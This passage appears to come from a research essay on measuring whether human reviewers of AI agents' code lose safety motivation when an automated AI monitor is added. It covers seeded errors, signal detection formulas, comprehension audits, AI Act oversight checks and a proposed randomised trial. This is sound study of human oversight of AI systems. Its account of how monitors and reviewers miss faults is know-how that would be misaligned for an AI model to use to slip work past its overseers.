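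Gaze and heart signals were less useful. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and at first the people who resolved defects seemed to move their eyes less. But 16 people had resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and when the researchers compared each person's success with their failure, most of the differences disappeared and one reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not separate successes from failures. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory work that estimated mental load with better than 90% accuracy, but that work relied on body-worn and eye-tracking sensors. Mental load also differs from motivation, because someone can work hard at a task without caring how it turns out.

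Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing a person with themselves. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. Differences between people meant little, probably because people use the scale differently. This is a good reason to question the same reviewers repeatedly instead of comparing one team's average with another's.

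The experiment measured how well people checked, not how much they cared. It had no AI monitor, and everyone had the automatic checks, so it can't show whether having another checker made people do less. One participant said the tasks deserved less effort because they felt low stakes, but work on a real payments system might not feel that way. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. A comparison between two groups of reviewers needs to use the same defects for both, or differences in difficulty could easily hide the effect of a monitor.

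### Seeded errors

Seeded errors, or planted faults, give a real catch rate, which ordinary work rarely does, because the tester knows the right answers.

Airports provide the main precedent. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they catch too few of the fake weapons projected onto X-rays. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the projected weapons.

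The projected weapons don't always look real, though. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and about a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. A weapon might seem to pass through another object, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Some of the 88% may therefore reflect skill at spotting fakes. In code review, a planted bug could similarly stand out because its style doesn't match the agent's. Real faults from the company's own agents would make better test material, but the test would then cover only the kinds of fault that somebody has already found.

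Seeding errors also changes the motivation it is supposed to measure. It makes faults more common and gives people feedback, which Riz à Porta and colleagues point out supports motivation at work. A company that seeds errors all the time might keep its reviewers motivated and correctly find no loss, but that result wouldn't show whether reviewers lose motivation at companies that don't seed errors. A researcher studying those companies should seed errors sparingly and withhold the results from reviewers until the study ends.

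### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory can show whether a lower catch rate reflects lower sensitivity (d′) or a higher threshold for objecting (c), as long as the company also counts how often the reviewer rejects sound work. With H for the catch rate, F for the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −Φ⁻¹(F).

Suppose two reviewers start out the same, and both later catch 50% of seeded errors instead of 60%.

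| | Seeded errors caught | Sound items rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers at first | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| Ines later | 50% | 2.5% | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Her colleague later | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Ines can still tell good work from bad but has become more reluctant to object. Her colleague objects to sound work as often as before but has become somewhat worse at telling the difference, perhaps because he is tired or has stopped reading properly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI often miss shifts like Ines's because they report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI.

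These figures are unreliable for any one person. A reviewer who catches all ten of her seeded errors has a catch rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. Even with the correction, ten errors are too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so an employer shouldn't judge her by her score.

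A higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer cares less, because a monitor also changes how much evidence she should want. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a reviewer with an automated aid should use two thresholds, a low one for items the aid has flagged and a high one for the rest.

A monitor can make a reviewer much less likely to catch a fault even if she cares as much as before. Suppose one item in ten is faulty, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a reviewer has a d′ of 2. Her best threshold alone is 1, and she catches 84% of the faults. Now add a monitor that flags 80% of the faults and 5% of the sound items. If its mistakes are independent of hers, her best threshold for the items it passes rises to 1.78, and she catches only 59% of the faults among them. If she then came to mind a miss only half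 as much, her threshold would rise by a further 0.35, less than half the shift caused by the monitor. To separate a loss of motivation from that shift, a researcher would have to know the monitor's accuracy and what the reviewer believes about it.

### Questionnaires

Researchers could ask people how much they care. Safety motivation, psychological ownership and felt responsibility need separate questions, because each can change without the others. Invented examples, in that order, are "It is worth my time to report a hazard outside my own task", "This system's problems are my problems" and "If a harmful change got through, I would be partly to blame".

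Most people will agree in a survey that safety matters, which leaves little room to detect a fall in motivation. They may also think their answers affect their job. Some may lower their standards without noticing and still rate themselves as highly committed.

Existing scales were mostly made for other purposes. The safety motivation scale that Neal and Griffin used with hospital staff is partly about people's own physical safety, which is rarely at stake in code review. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues measured motivation with one statement about having fun and disengagement with one about feeling disconnected from the task. Those statements suit a study of how people experience oversight, but a bored reviewer who cares a lot about customers would score badly on both.

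People can even become frustrated because they care about their work. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. A low job satisfaction score would be poor evidence that such people had stopped caring whether students got fair marks.

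Questionnaires are still worth using because nothing else measures felt responsibility directly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares how responsible people feel with their measured contribution to a decision. A company could make the same comparison with employees who work beside a monitor. They may feel less responsible because they correctly judge that they contribute less, and the comparison would help the company avoid mistaking this for a loss of motivation.

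### Reports that nobody asked for

Premise 3 of the erosion argument is mainly about voluntary safety work, so the most relevant evidence is what people report without being asked. A company can count the messages people send the security team about things outside their jobs, the near misses they describe voluntarily, and the fixes they propose.

The raw count of near-miss reports depends on how many hazards there are to notice. If a monitor prevents half of the near misses, people will report fewer of them without caring any less about safety. A new reporting button could raise the count, and so could a manager who praises whoever files the most reports. Reports are also rare, so a small team's total may double or halve by chance.

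Planted hazards solve part of this problem. The company could give every reviewer the same chance to notice a problem outside both the review and the monitor's scope, such as an agent account whose listed permissions are far too broad, and record who reports it. This is a seeded error for voluntary work, and it would detect failures like Ines not writing her message about the passwords. But a reviewer might not report the account because she never saw it, so the company would need to ask everyone afterwards whether they had noticed it. Some who noticed will say they hadn't, because that is less embarrassing than admitting they didn't bother to report it.

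### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a version for AI companies in which independent auditors choose a contribution, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display information but not to answer the auditors' questions. If they fail, any release that depends on the work must wait until they have closed the gaps in their understanding.

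An audit of how well people understand a system could reveal a loss of ownership fairly early, since people come to feel that something is theirs partly by knowing it well. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that when AI models drive the research, people are losing both "the ability and the will" to make it truly their own. An audit tests only the ability, because somebody can understand a system perfectly and not care what it does to customers, or care a great deal and be unable to keep up with it.

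The paper relies on short notice to keep people from cramming for an audit, and on group responsibility and a ban on punishing individuals to keep them from becoming scapegoats. Nobody has tried the full procedure at a leading AI company, so it isn't known whether these measures would work.

It also takes fewer audits to find a problem than to measure its growth. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A company would need about 100 audits before a monitor arrived and another 100 after to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 25%.

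### Checklists and tests of oversight

Because these methods take so much work, many companies will prefer a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss this choice for the EU's AI Act in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Article 14 of the act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Among other things, these people must be able to stop the system and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that an amending regulation has postponed these duties for most such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

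An auditor could confirm that a company has warned its reviewers about over-reliance, trained them and installed a stop button, even if those reviewers never catch anything. Langer and colleagues contrast this kind of checklist with empirical tests, in which reviewers oversee a system for a set time and the tester records whether they notice its errors and override them correctly.

Their objections to the empirical approach apply to nearly every instrument described here. The tests are expensive and need people who know how to run psychological studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test when the AI or the staff change. For some harms, such as unfairness, people also disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that it is hard to establish that over-reliance distorted a decision when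 there is no agreed right answer. Seeded errors avoid that difficulty for clear-cut faults, such as a wrongly deleted directory, but not for judgement calls.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by testing when a checklist gives no clear answer. That would be too late to catch a loss of motivation, because no checklist item would change from yes to no when Ines stops caring. A company would therefore need to run at least a small test on a schedule.

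### A randomised trial

None of these instruments can show on its own that a monitor caused a loss of motivation, but a randomised trial that combined them could. No such trial seems to exist yet. One possible design would randomly assign code reviewers to three groups for three months:

1. One group has no monitor.
2. Another has a hidden monitor, which removes the faults it catches before the reviewer sees the work.
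3. The last group has the same monitor and knows about it, including what it does and doesn't cover.

All the reviewers would get the same seeded errors, chosen from faults that the monitor misses, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent a false verdict.

A hidden monitor can affect reviewers only by changing the work that reaches them, mainly by making faults rarer. If reviewers with a hidden monitor do worse than reviewers with no monitor, the rarity of faults is the likely cause. If reviewers who know about the monitor do worse still, knowing about it explains the further drop. To separate diffusion of responsibility from over-reliance, researchers could tell the reviewers in this last group that the monitor checks every item, then show them its verdict on a random half. Over-reliance should appear mainly on the items with a visible verdict, whereas diffusion should affect both halves.

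Within each group, half of the reviewers would put their names on their approvals and have to explain what they had checked if something went wrong. The other half would approve as a team. If accountability helps mainly the reviewers who know about the monitor, that would suggest diffusion of responsibility or social loafing. To detect risk compensation, the researchers should also record the size of changes, the permissions that agents receive and the length of unattended runs. For this they would have to assign whole teams to each group, so that developers are in the same group as the people who review their work.

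After three months, the researchers would turn the monitor off, tell everyone who knew about it that it was off, and keep measuring for at least two more months. Studies of AI assistants suggest that some effects outlast the AI's help. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four experiments with 3,562 people. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. People who went from working with the AI to working alone became less motivated and more bored. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. After the AI had helped them, participants did worse and gave up more often when they worked without it.

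In both cases the AI did the work instead of checking it, and people may have disliked the next task only because it was dull by comparison. That effect should fade within days or weeks, so the trial needs a long period without the monitor. It should also compare reviewers who lost a monitor with reviewers who never had one, because a deadline or a round of layoffs could lower everyone's motivation at the same time.

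The results would support premise 3 if reviewers who had known about the monitor reported fewer of the planted hazards outside its scope than the other groups did, and still reported fewer two months after it was removed. Lost skill would be an unlikely explanation if their sensitivity to seeded errors had recovered by then. If their reporting returned to normal as soon as the monitor was off, they had probably just been dividing their effort sensibly.

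### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors and the trial should be able to detect a fall to 50%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. These choices give the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the formula for the number of seeded errors in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 387.

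That would be 387 reviewers with one error each. Giving each reviewer more errors reduces the number of people, but not in proportion, because a careful person tends to catch most of hers and a careless one tends to miss them. If each reviewer gets k errors and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the number of reviewers is n × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k. With ρ at 0.1, this gives:

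| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 387 |
| 5 | 109 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 20 | 57 |
| 50 | 46 |

Ten errors per reviewer seems a sensible compromise. Using 50 would require 28 fewer people per group, but reviewers would see so many errors that the trial would no longer resemble ordinary work. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 may be slightly cautious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 of the 35 people with results for both silent defects caught only one, which implies a correlation of about 0.05, though this is based on very little data.

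Three groups of 74 reviewers, 222 in all, are enough to compare the monitor conditions, but not to test whether named responsibility helps more with a known monitor than without one. To detect a ten-point difference between those two effects, the trial would need about 148 people in each of its six combinations, or 888 in all. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would raise these numbers, because people on the same team tend to behave alike.

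Premise 3 also depends more on whether reviewers report hazards outside the monitor's scope than on whether they catch seeded errors. Suppose each reviewer gets one planted hazard of this kind, and 40% report it when there is no monitor. Detecting a fall to 30% takes about 356 people per group. A trial with only 74 per group could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more, so it might find no significant loss even if one had occurred. Few companies have a thousand reviewers to spare, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

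### Deception and the harm a seeded error can do

The trial requires some deception. Reviewers with a hidden monitor don't know it is there, and no reviewer can know which faults are planted. The usual remedy is to ask reviewers for general consent to a study of code review in which some of the work is artificial and the researchers withhold some details until the end. But reviewers who hear this may suspect a hidden monitor, which blurs the difference between the groups. The researchers could ask participants at the end what they had believed. The researchers should also let participants withdraw their data, and promise beforehand that managers will never see individual results. Without that promise, the trial becomes employee monitoring, which can itself damage goodwill.

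An experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, shows the risk of testing reviewers without their consent. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota wrote a paper on slipping deliberately faulty changes past the volunteers who review the kernel's code. In April 2021, another faulty change arrived from the university. It came from a different developer's experimental tool for finding bugs and had nothing to do with the experiment, as Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* recounts. But the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman told its author to stop "wasting our time", according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. Once reviewers knew they had been tricked, they stopped giving honest mistakes the benefit of the doubt. Colleagues at a company could react in the same way, and a trial that made reviewers cynical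 would cause some of the loss it was meant to measure.

Planted errors can work as intended and still do damage if something else fails. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray monitor. AviationPros reports that she pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test, but it didn't respond. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, points out that the staff did everything right. One machine's fault shut down the whole airport because nobody had designed the system to contain a small failure.

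In software the greater danger is that nobody notices the planted error and it reaches customers. The safest method is the one in Anthropic's test, where approving the dangerous command ran nothing. For code changes, the company could put the planted error in a separate copy of the code that it can't release. Somebody outside the trial should hold a list of every planted item and be reachable at any hour, so that a worried reviewer can find out whether an item was planted before she alerts her colleagues. The agent account with excessive permissions should be a dummy with no real access, because an attacker might find it before any reviewer does.
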